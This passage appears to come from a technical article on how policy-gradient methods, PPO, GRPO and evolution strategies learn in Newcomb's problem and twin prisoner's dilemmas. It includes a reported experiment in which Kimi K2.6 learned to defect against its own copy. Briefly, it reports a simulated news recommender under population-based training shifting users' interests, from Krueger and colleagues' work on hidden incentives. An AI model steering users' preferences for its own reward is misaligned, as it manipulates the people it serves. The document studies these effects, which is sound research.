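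More elaborate baselines sharpen the comparison between actions. *Look Back* (Ranganath, 2026) uses a model that takes an observed episode and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same environmental randomness. The predicted return serves as the baseline, which separates the effects of an action from luck. In Newcomb's problem, a model that treated the opaque box's contents as part of that randomness would compare 10 for taking one box with 15 for taking both when the opaque box was full, and 0 with 5 when it was empty. Taking both boxes would therefore lead by 5 in every round.

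Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, takes several gradient steps on each batch. It multiplies each sample's advantage, here its reward minus the baseline, by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first step the ratio is 1, so PPO's gradient equals that of REINFORCE with a baseline.

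Clipping limits how far PPO moves towards two-boxing in one update, but it doesn't reverse the direction. Suppose the predictor made one prediction for the whole batch, so that the advantages are exactly −0.5 for one-boxing and +4.5 for two-boxing. PPO's objective then rises by 5 per unit decrease in p, the probability of one-boxing, until p reaches 0.88. Two-boxing is then 1.2 times as likely as it was in the batch, and clipping removes any further gain from making it more likely. The objective still rises by 0.5 per unit decrease in p, because the one-boxing samples have a negative advantage, until p reaches 0.72.

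Basu and colleagues prove a lemma that splits the change in expected return into the gain from using the new policy in the old environment and the effect of the environment's response. PPO's objective includes only the first term. Moving from p = 0.9 to 0.88 gains 0.10 while the box is still full 90% of the time, but the predictor's response then lowers the return by 0.20. PPO's objective therefore rises by 0.10 even though J falls by 0.10.

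Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer contributes to its own baseline, which shrinks the expected update slightly, to 15/16 in a group of 16. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the step. If the whole group shares one prediction, the two-boxing answers score above average whenever the group contains both actions. When all the answers choose the same action, which happens in about 19% of groups of 16 at p = 0.9, the group has no effect.

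### Policies at which learning stops

For a softmax policy in a single decision, the expected update to the parameter of action a is proportional to

π_θ(a) × (q_π(a) − Σ π_θ(b) q_π(b)).

The gradient for an action is zero if the agent never takes that action or if the action's value equals the average. A policy is therefore stationary when all the actions it uses are equally good, given the prediction. Bell and colleagues call such policies weakly ratifiable. They prove that learners which estimate action values can settle only on weakly ratifiable policies, even if they stop trying some actions.

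In Newcomb's problem the stationary points are p = 0 and p = 1. Always one-boxing (p = 1) is stationary because an agent that never two-boxes never samples the higher reward. But this point is unstable, since any small probability of two-boxing grows, slowly at first. At the learning rate used in the table above, p takes about 200 updates to fall from 0.999 to 0.9, then only five more to reach 0.12.

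Researchers on performative reinforcement learning have proved related results for larger problems. Mandal and colleagues show that a learner on their regularised problem converges to a performatively stable policy even if it takes gradient steps instead of retraining fully each time. According to Basu and colleagues, Mandal's group left open whether policy-gradient methods can find stable policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) gives a partial answer for several agents learning at once, in games where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. When every player follows its own policy gradient, at least one of the joint policies reached during training is close to a stable equilibrium, up to an error that depends on how the environment responds.

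### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copy

A large language model also learned to defect in prisoner's dilemmas against its own copy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note on the forum LessWrong, describes the experiment, which used Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The prompts presented the game in everyday terms and avoided words such as "cooperate" and "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised it. In one prompt, Kimi is one of two vendors at a fair who each choose whether to hold the standard price or slash it, and the other vendor is another instance of the same model reading the same sheet.

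| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

If p is the probability of cooperating, the expected return is 2p − 1 for cooperating, 2p for defecting, and J = p for the policy overall. Defecting always returns 1 more than cooperating, but J rises with the probability of cooperating, as it does with the probability of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

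Some prompts raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. If the other payoffs stayed the same, J in those prompts is 9p − 8p², which peaks at p = 9/16. A policy that mixes the two actions at that rate then earns more than full cooperation, because the 10 for defecting against a cooperator more than makes up for the −1 for cooperating with a defector.

At each training step, the experimenters took 32 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each. They scored each response by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15 in its group. They subtracted the group's average score, as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 14 responses cooperate and 2 defect. A cooperator scores 11/15, or about 0.73, and a defector scores 28/15, or about 1.87. The group average is 0.875, so training makes the defecting responses and the reasoning that led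 to them more likely.

The experimenters preferred this scoring to real pairings because it is less noisy. In a group with two cooperators and two defectors, one of the three possible pairings puts the cooperators together and the defectors together. The cooperators then get 1 point each and the defectors get nothing, so this pairing reinforces cooperation. In the other two pairings, each cooperator gets −1 and each defector gets 2, so defection still scores higher on average across all three.

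Before training, Kimi's cooperation rate varied between prompts. In a sample response from the first step, it went back and forth at length, concluded that identical copies would choose alike, and held its price. Training converged after 70 steps. A commenter on the note put the average reward at 0.95 before training and 0.001 afterwards. With these payoffs, an average so close to zero means Kimi almost always defected.

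After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when the experimenters asked which decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

The experimenters chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror it directly. They expect weaker and noisier pressure in more general multi-agent training. The experiment is better evidence about the direction of GRPO's updates than about how much they matter in practice.

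The commenter who supplied the reward figures thought that a fall of this size showed a catastrophic fault in the algorithm. The experimenters replied that such algorithms improve a policy against opponents whose behaviour stays fixed, and the payoffs support this. Against a player who cooperates 95% of the time, constant defection earns 1.9 and cooperating 95% of the time earns 0.95. Against a constant defector, the same two policies earn 0 and −0.95. Training therefore improves the policy against either opponent, but it also turns the policy's copy into a defector, so the reward falls from 0.95 to 0.

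### The dispute over PPO

Another commenter accepted that GRPO leads to causal behaviour but argued that PPO leads to evidential behaviour. A critic replied that PPO is mostly REINFORCE with probability ratios and clipping. All runs in a large batch share the same p, so the defecting runs earn more. Small batches give the same result on average.

The defender of the evidential reading answered that a learner in this position already knows p, and that EDT also favours two-boxing when p is known. On this reading, PPO would follow EDT and still two-box. The reading's opponent thought this extra step was unnecessary and suspected that the two sides differed only in terminology, since both accounts predict the same behaviour.

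The two accounts do differ when an evaluator, such as another AI model, sets the reward. Suppose the evaluator sees only the agent's action and awards the expected payoff, assuming the predictor is right 90% of the time. The reward is 9 for one-boxing and 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 for two-boxing, so PPO would learn to one-box. If the evaluator calculated the expected payoff from p instead, it would award 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, and PPO would learn to two-box. The defender of the evidential reading meant such evaluators, citing a paper by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, and agreed that PPO behaves causally when the rewards come directly from the payoff matrix.

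The same commenter also suggested showing each instance a random number before the prediction, so that p would differ between runs. The opponent replied that a network able to set p separately for each number would face a separate Newcomb's problem for each, and would learn to two-box in all of them. The conclusion holds for other networks too. If the predictor responds to the p for the number shown, the expected REINFORCE update is −5 times the gradient of the average p. A small enough step in that direction lowers the average p, unless that gradient is zero. (Batches in which each run has different weights need a separate analysis, as do predictors that know the agent's random draw.)

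### Rewarding the team's total

For developers who want high average scores in games between copies, the experimenters suggest rewarding each player with the total of both players' points. Two cooperators then receive 2 each, a cooperator and a defector receive 1 each, and two defectors receive nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected reward is 1 + p for cooperating and p for defecting, so REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all favour cooperation. In the group with 14 cooperators and 2 defectors, a cooperator would score about 1.87 and a defector about 0.93.

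This change restores exactly the missing term. If the matrix A holds one player's rewards, the total for both players is A + Aᵀ. The action term for the total is (A + Aᵀ)π, which is also the exact gradient of a single player's expected return against its copy. An ordinary sampled policy gradient on the team's total therefore follows the gradient of the individual reward. In the prompts where defecting against a cooperator earned 10, this method would lead to p = 9/16, where the average reward is highest.

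The experimenters think AI companies probably already use team rewards when they train models to work as groups of subagents. One drawback is that each agent's reward also varies with the other agents' choices. This adds noise, so a larger team needs more samples to identify the effect of one agent's action.

Team reward leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because a cooperator gives its partner 2 points and loses 1 itself, and the total includes both amounts. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor receives no payoff, so the team's total is just the player's own reward, and the sampled gradient still favours taking both boxes.

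## Why do evolution strategies learn to take one box?

An evolution strategy (ES) compares slightly altered copies of a policy and moves towards those that earned the most, whereas sampled policy gradients compare the actions of a single policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to each copy separately, so copies that one-box more often also find the opaque box full more often. ES therefore learns to one-box, although it has no model of the predictor and never computes the predictor term.

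### The algorithm

Ingo Rechenberg's original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better of the two. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied a later version to neural networks that control simulated robots and play Atari games. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ. Each has one entry per parameter, and each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
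2. For each vector, run the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation.
3. Record the return Fᵢ that this policy earns.
4. Add α × (1/n) Σ Fᵢεᵢ/σ to θ, where α is the learning rate.

A perturbation with a high return pulls θ strongly in its own direction, and one with a low return pulls weakly.

The average update is the gradient of a smoothed version of the expected return,

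J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)],

which replaces the return at each point with an average over nearby policies. The proof uses the log-derivative trick again, but applies it to the perturbed parameters instead of the action. The perturbed parameters θ + σε are a random draw from a normal distribution centred on θ, and the score of that draw is ε/σ. Hence

∇J_σ(θ) = E[F ε/σ].

F is the return the perturbed policy earns after the predictor responds to it, so the estimate includes both the action term and the predictor term. If σ is small, J_σ is close to J wherever J is smooth. Smoothing also gives J_σ a gradient at jumps in J, such as those a predictor with a sharp threshold creates.

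In the Newcomb example, J = 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of one-boxing. The gradient of J_σ is therefore 5 times the average slope of p at the perturbed parameters. Raising θ always raises p, so this average slope is positive, and ES moves towards one-boxing on average for every θ and σ.

### Two opposite perturbations

Salimans and colleagues reduce noise by testing each perturbation together with its opposite. Suppose θ = 0, so p = 0.5, and the learner tries ε = +1 and ε = −1 with σ = 1. The first policy one-boxes with probability 0.731 and earns 8.66 on average. The second one-boxes with probability 0.269 and earns 6.34. The estimate is

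(8.66 × 1 + 6.34 × (−1)) / 2 = +1.16.

The exact gradient at this point is +1.25, and the sampled policy gradient is −1.25. With σ = 0.1, the two perturbed policies earn 7.62 and 7.38, and the evolution strategies estimate of the gradient is +1.249.

ES doesn't record which actions the policies took. If the policy with ε = +1 happens to take both boxes and finds the million, it earns 15, and the update still moves θ up, towards one-boxing. After the same round, REINFORCE would make two-boxing more likely.

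These figures are long-run averages, and a single round is much noisier because it returns 0, 5, 10 or 15. If each policy plays only one round, the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of about 7 when σ = 1 and about 8 when σ = 0.1. The true differences are 2.31 and 0.25, so the learner needs about 9 pairs in the first case and about 1,000 in the second before the average difference is as large as its standard error. Small perturbations give a more accurate gradient on average but need far more samples.

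### Where the randomness enters

OpenAI's *evolution strategies* describes ES as a form of REINFORCE in which the agent's "action" is to output a whole parameter vector. On this view, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary environment. The agent acts by choosing a policy, and the contents of the box depend on that action.

REINFORCE learns to two-box and ES learns to one-box because each method credits a random draw only with what follows from it. Both multiply the return by the gradient of the draw's log-probability, so any part of the return that doesn't depend on the draw cancels on average, as a baseline does. The prediction's effect on the return therefore cancels in REINFORCE, which draws an action after the predictor has read the policy, but not in ES, which draws the parameters before the predictor reads them.

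Salimans and colleagues describe REINFORCE and evolution strategies (ES) as two ways of smoothing a decision problem. REINFORCE adds noise to actions, while ES adds noise to parameters. In ordinary environments, their gradient estimates differ mainly in variance, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode for REINFORCE but does not depend on it for ES. In a predictor environment, the two estimates can also have opposite signs.

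The principle implies that ES should two-box if the predictor doesn't see the perturbation. Suppose the predictor reads the unperturbed parameters θ, perhaps from a saved copy of the program, while the perturbed policies play. At θ = 0, the box is then full half the time for every perturbed policy. The policy with ε = +1 earns 6.34, and the policy with ε = −1 earns 8.66 because the second policy takes the transparent box more often. The gradient estimate is −1.16, so ES learns to take both boxes.

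A predictor might also read the perturbed policy in a share w of the rounds and the unperturbed policy in the rest. The perturbed policy's return then changes by 10w − 5 per unit increase in its p, so ES favours one-boxing only if w exceeds 0.5.

### Shared and separate perturbations

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy is a second test. With the payoffs used to train Kimi K2.6, an agent that cooperates with probability p against a copy that cooperates with probability q earns 2q − p on average. If both copies carry the same perturbation, q equals p and the return is p, so ES favours cooperation. If each copy has its own perturbation, an agent's perturbation changes p but not q. Lowering p then raises the return, so ES favours defection.

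| Situation at θ = 0, σ = 1 | Average return, ε = +1 | Average return, ε = −1 | ES estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor reads the perturbed policy | 8.66 | 6.34 | +1.16 |
| Newcomb, predictor reads the unperturbed policy | 6.34 | 8.66 | −1.16 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shared perturbation | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.23 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, separate perturbations | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.23 |

A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* also proposed ES in which the clones' weights receive identical perturbations. If the two perturbations instead have correlation ρ, the expected ES update is proportional to 2ρ − 1, so ES learns to cooperate when ρ is above one half. ES also learns to cooperate when each player's reward is the team's total, p + q, even if the perturbations are separate.

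Another commenter asked whether adding random noise to each run's weights would stop GRPO from learning to two-box. The reply was a guess that it might, depending on the numbers. The result also depends on which weights the learner uses to calculate the score. If it uses the noisy weights that produced the action, each run is ordinary REINFORCE on its own policy, and the average update still favours two-boxing.

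If the learner uses the original weights instead, it credits each action with that action's average reward across all the noisy policies. Suppose p = 0.5 for the original weights, and noise gives half the runs p = 0.88 and the other half p = 0.12. Most of the one-boxing then comes from the runs with p = 0.88, which usually find a full box. One-boxing rounds average 7.9 and two-boxing rounds 7.1, so the update favours one-boxing. With milder noise, which gives p = 0.73 and p = 0.27, the averages are 6.1 and 8.9, and the update favours two-boxing. In this example, the update favours one-boxing when the variance of p across the runs exceeds half its largest possible value, p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p across the runs.

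### Other methods that score whole policies

Finite differences are the simplest alternative to ES. The learner raises one parameter slightly and measures the return, then lowers it and measures again. It estimates the slope by dividing the difference between the returns by the difference between the parameter values, and repeats this for every parameter. ES becomes this method if each perturbation changes only one parameter.

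Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes all the parameters at once in a random direction. Parameter-exploring policy gradients draw a parameter vector at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. Salimans and colleagues treat both as other names for the ES estimator with normally distributed noise. Despite their name, parameter-exploring policy gradients therefore behave like ES in Newcomb's problem, not like REINFORCE.

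Random search tries many perturbations and keeps or combines the best. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, drawing 500 perturbations around a model's pretrained weights, compared with 5,000 for an earlier method, RandOpt. Like ES, all these methods favour one-boxing provided the predictor responds to each altered policy.

### A zeroth-order method with a guarantee

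Chen and Huang designed a method of this kind for environments that respond to the policy. It is "zeroth-order" (it uses measured returns and no derivatives), and it changes the action probabilities directly. In each iteration, the learner picks N random directions u. The changes in each state add up to zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1. For each direction, the learner evaluates the policies π + δu and π − δu, where δ is a small number, each in the environment that responds to it. The learner then uses the differences between the paired returns to estimate the exact gradient.

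The learner then takes a Frank–Wolfe step. In each state, it finds the action with the highest estimated gradient and moves the policy a small fraction of the way towards always taking that action. It keeps every probability above a minimum to leave room for the next perturbations. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher estimated gradient, so the policy moves towards it until the entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, balances the gain.

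The method needs a number of policy evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε now stands for the allowed error relative to the best achievable value. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations. The guarantee holds with any chosen probability below 1, under the conditions already described.

The condition that the entropy bonus outweigh the environment's response is very strict. In the Newcomb example, Chen and Huang's formula requires a bonus strength λ of about 57, and with a bonus that large, the best policy one-boxes only 52% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A much weaker bonus would be enough in this example because J is linear in p.

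Chen and Huang tested the zeroth-order method in a simulated environment with 5 states and 4 actions, where the reward for an action equals the policy's probability of taking it. A policy that chooses uniformly gets 0.25 per step, while one that always takes the same action in a state gets 1. Starting from the uniform policy, the method reached a much higher return, while repeated retraining did not change the policy. This comparison is weak because the uniform policy is performatively stable, which means retraining cannot move away from it. The bonus in the test was also far too small to meet the condition in the proof, so the proof's guarantee does not explain the good result.

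### Population-based training

Some training systems use a policy gradient inside a loop that selects whole policies. In population-based training (PBT), which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, several learners train in parallel. In the usual version, the system compares their scores at regular intervals and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly changes hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). PBT doesn't add noise to the parameters, but the learners' policies still differ because of different starting points and chance events in training.

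*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this outer loop can reverse what the inner learner learns on its own. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. The inner learner is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it ignores the next reward. On its own, it almost always learned to defect. With PBT as the outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, particularly in large populations with short intervals between selections.

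Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. Selection can depend on rewards over a longer period than the inner learner uses. It can also exploit a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so receives a higher reward. Only the second explanation carries over to a single round of Newcomb's problem. It also fits their finding that PBT produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step, based on a single reward.

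Krueger and colleagues tested each explanation separately. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if the outer loop summed rewards over more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, has no outer loop. With the discount factor again set to 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its estimates came mostly from steps on which the current and previous actions matched, so the estimated values of cooperation and defection were about equal.

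They tried to hide the incentive again with "context swapping", which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. Each learner then faces a different learner's previous action, so its cooperation benefits a competitor. Like separate perturbations, this breaks the link between a policy and the behaviour it faces. Cooperation fell almost to the level without PBT, although it still reached 20% in some runs with 10 learners and selection after every step.

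In a simulated news recommender, PBT raised accuracy faster but changed the users' interests faster and further. Context swapping did not work well there.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues later applied PBT to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). They trained eight learners with policy-gradient methods and periodically compared their validation scores. A learner in the bottom quarter received new hyperparameters if it trailed the best by a set margin, and a copy of a stronger learner's weights if it trailed by a larger margin. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, the population outperformed eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

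These benchmarks contain no predictor. In an environment with one, the two loops would conflict, because the policy gradient would move every learner towards two-boxing while selection would favour the learners that one-boxed most. The result would depend heavily on how often selection occurred. At the learning rate used earlier for REINFORCE, p falls from 0.9 to 0.12 in five updates, so if selection occurred only after hundreds of updates, there would be hardly any one-boxing left to copy.

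### What it costs to compare policies

Finite differences need two measurements per parameter, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. ES needs far fewer because each perturbation tests all the parameters together. Even so, researchers long expected it to fail on large models. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters in general non-smooth problems, but they argue that the difficulty of the task matters more. For example, feeding a linear model a second copy of its inputs doubles the parameters without making the problem harder.

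*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to train all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, ES raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for GRPO. ES scored highest on all seven models tested, using the same hyperparameters for each, while PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each model.

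Why 30 perturbations are enough is the subject of Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Like Qiu and colleagues, they standardize the returns in each population to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the simplest case they analyse, where the return changes linearly with the parameters, the update has two parts:

- a part along the gradient, with average length α;
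- a random part at right angles to it, with typical length α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of perturbations.

With 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the random part of the update is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. It does little harm because language models tolerate large random changes to their parameters. The harm depends on how sharply the return curves downwards around the current parameters, and it is inversely proportional to the number of perturbations. Once the harm is small, more perturbations bring little improvement. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments on Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 perturbations.

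The paradox in the title is that for much of training, every perturbed model did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some perturbations do better. Dailey and colleagues explain that nearly all perturbations in a high-dimensional space have the same length, so they all reduce performance by a similar amount. Standardizing removes this shared reduction, and the remaining differences show which directions are better.

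Perturbations can also be too small. In the Sudoku experiments, measurement noise hid the differences between models when σ was too low. In Newcomb's problem, the random contents of the box add the same kind of noise, as the comparison of 9 pairs with 1,000 showed.

Other studies found that the required population varies. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models need fewer perturbations. With equal computation, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more than ES did, while ES was better at producing at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) traces some failures of very small populations to the standardization of scores. If both models in a population of two get the same number of answers right, their standardized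 scores are zero and nothing changes.

The same can happen in Newcomb's problem if the policy does not randomize. In Qiu and colleagues' method, each perturbed model always chooses its most likely next word, so all the randomness is in the parameters. In the one-parameter example, such a model takes one box if its parameter is above 0 and both boxes otherwise. If θ starts at −3σ, about 96% of populations of 30 contain no one-boxer. Every model in those populations earns 5, so ES has no differences in reward to learn from.

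*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies (ES) still often take substantial GPU time. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which reduces this time by building the perturbation of each large weight matrix from much thinner matrices. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), very large populations can then run almost as fast as the model normally does, and even the thinnest version keeps nearly all the sampling efficiency of ordinary ES when the weight matrices are wide.

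None of these language-model experiments included a predictor, which would have to respond separately to every perturbed policy. A run with 30 perturbations and 500 updates, like those on Sudoku, would need 15,000 responses. In their small test environment, Chen and Huang used about 800,000 policy evaluations for a policy with 15 free parameters. A predictor that runs the agent's code could respond that often, but human drivers could not.

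Drivers might also respond to a manufacturer's cars as a group. If 30 slightly different versions shared the same roads and reputation, each would bear only a thirtieth of the effect its driving style had on other drivers' expectations. ES would then favour the versions that give way most, which is the equivalent of two-boxing. The manufacturer could prevent this by releasing each version in its own city, so that each had a separate reputation.

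## Does it matter whether the policy is random and what the predictor sees?

In most of the examples so far, the predictor knew the agent's action probabilities but not which action the agent would draw. A predictor can know more or less than this, and the difference can reverse which choice a sampled policy gradient reinforces, even when every policy's expected return stays the same.

### What a predictor can read

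Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula, and its starting number, called the seed, determines all the numbers that follow. A predictor that has both the program and the seed can work out which action the program will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains no advantage, while one who can predict each move wins every game.

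A distribution-reading predictor knows the action probabilities but not which action will be drawn, and an action-reading predictor knows both. A predictor may also have only a few runs of a copy of the agent, each with its own seed, or only a record of past behaviour and personal details. For each case, the table gives the chance that the box is full when the agent one-boxes with probability p. The prizes are the usual 10 and 5, and both slopes are per unit of p.

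| What the predictor uses | Full box if the agent one-boxes | Full box if it two-boxes | Slope of J | Sampled policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | p | p | +5 | −5 |
| One run of a copy with another seed | p | p | +5 | −5 |
| The seed, and so the action | 1 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| A record the policy can't change | c | c | −5 | −5 |

The last row covers predictors that rely on facts such as age or education. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers how much changing the agent's decision rule would change the chance of each prediction. A two-boxing rule earns more on average if that change is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.5 in the numerical example and 0.001 with Nozick's amounts. A new decision rule does not alter the agent's age or schooling, so even evolution strategies (ES) learn to two-box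 against this predictor.

If the predictor instead sees a record of the agent's own actions, each action affects later predictions. REINFORCE can then learn to one-box, as in the earlier two-round example, if later rewards count for enough. When the predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round, the discount factor γ must be above 0.5. When the chance of a full box equals the share of one-boxing in the last ten rounds, the benefit arrives more slowly and γ must be above about 0.87. ES can also learn to one-box, but only if each perturbed policy plays long enough to build its own record.

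### Two predictors with the same expected return

Against an action-reading predictor, one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5. The expected return is

J = 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p,

exactly as with the distribution-reading predictor. The two agree because the reward is the content of the opaque box plus, for two-boxers, the content of the transparent one. Its average depends on how often the box is full and how often the agent two-boxes, but not on how often the two coincide.

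The sampled policy gradient depends on how often the prediction and the action match. In 100 rounds at p = 0.9, the 90 one-boxing rounds each pay 10 and have a score of +0.1, which adds 90 to the estimate. The 10 two-boxing rounds each pay 5 and have a score of −0.9, which subtracts 45. The total is +45, so REINFORCE makes one-boxing more likely. With the distribution-reading predictor, the total for the same policy was −45.

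This proves that the sampled policy gradient does not follow J. Every policy has the same expected return in both environments, so a method that followed J would make the same average update in both. ES does this, although the amount of noise differs, while REINFORCE moves in opposite directions in the two environments.

With an action-reading predictor, the action values are fixed at 10 and 5, so the predictor term is zero and the action term is the whole gradient. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can model Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts the action with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. They consider the distribution-reading version more realistic for AI, since a program can draw pseudo-random numbers while a predictor reads the probabilities from its source code. This reasoning holds only if the predictor doesn't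 know the seed.

The sampled gradient can favour one-boxing even if the seed leaks only occasionally. If the predictor sees the draw in a share s of the rounds and only the probabilities in the rest, the sampled gradient is 10s − 5, which favours one-boxing when s exceeds 0.5. With Nozick's amounts, the gradient is $1,000,000 × s − $1,000, so it favours one-boxing when the seed leaks in more than one of every 1,000 rounds. J is the same for every s.

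The same distinction affects the law of effect, a simple learning rule under which an agent repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld applies this rule to Newcomb-like problems in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018), and shows that an agent following it acts as evidential decision theory (EDT) advises. He considers random choices in a separate post, *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (2018). When choices are random, the result depends on whether the agent applies the rule to single actions or to whole policies. Against a predictor that reads the distribution, applying it to single actions favours two-boxing, while applying it to whole policies favours one-boxing.

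### Predictors with a threshold

A predictor may also convert the probabilities into a yes-or-no forecast, like the earlier one that fills the box only when p is at least 0.5. J then peaks at p = 0.5 but has a slope of −5 on both sides of it. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 and follows the slope first improves its return from 10.5 to almost 12.5. Its next step moves p below 0.5, and the return drops to about 2.5. The return then rises to 5 as the learner shifts to always two-boxing.

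With Nozick's amounts, the gain from mixing is small. The forum post *Cheating Omega* (Omega is the usual nickname for the predictor) considers a player who decides by quantum noise that the predictor can't foresee. A player who tosses two coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails earns $1,000,250 on average. As the chance of two-boxing rises toward 50%, the average approaches $1,000,500, $500 more than one-boxing earns.

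ES can detect the jump because its perturbed policies fall on both sides of it. At θ = 0, where p = 0.5, perturbations of size σ = 1 give two policies. The policy with ε = +1 one-boxes with probability 0.731, always finds a full box and earns 11.34. The policy with ε = −1 one-boxes with probability 0.269, always finds an empty box and earns 3.66. The estimate from this pair is +3.84, so ES moves away from the jump, towards one-boxing.

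How well this works depends on the size of the perturbations. With σ = 1, ES settles on average at p = 0.88 if it starts above about 0.12. With σ = 0.1, it settles at p = 0.57, which earns more (12.2 instead of 10.6), but it must start above about 0.43. From lower starting points, too few of the perturbed policies reach the threshold, and ES drifts to two-boxing.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty with collisions in robotics. Its simplest example is a step function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. The function's average over noisy inputs rises smoothly, but its derivative is 0 at every sampled input. Averaging the derivatives therefore gives 0, and because they are all the same, their variance doesn't reveal the error. An estimate computed from the function's values gets the slope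 of the average right. In the Newcomb example at θ = 0 and σ = 1, averaging the slopes of all the perturbed policies gives −1.03, while the estimate from their returns is +2.96.

Suh and colleagues classify REINFORCE as a method that uses values, because in robotics the random commands come before the collision. But in the threshold problem, the agent draws its action after the predictor has applied the threshold, so REINFORCE still favours two-boxing. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), combines value-based and derivative-based estimates, and drops the derivatives when a statistical test suggests that a jump is near.

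Thresholds arise naturally when the predictor has its own interests. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses $100,000. Alice breaks even on average if the robot cooperates with probability 5/6. Suppose she can see that probability and lends whenever she expects at least to break even. Bob's best robot then cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time and earns him about $33,300 on average, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates. If Alice can instead see the outcome of the robot's random draw, she lends only when it will cooperate, so Bob does best with a robot that always cooperates. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the expected return depends on whether the predictor sees the probability or the draw.

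Bob's advantage is limited if Alice has to pay to read the robot. Suppose reading it costs $2,000. She has no reason to pay if the robot leaves her with no profit, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues find that reading the probabilities can help both sides if Alice also has a safer option with smaller gains and losses. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to keep her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to cover the cost of reading it.

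### Estimating the policy from samples

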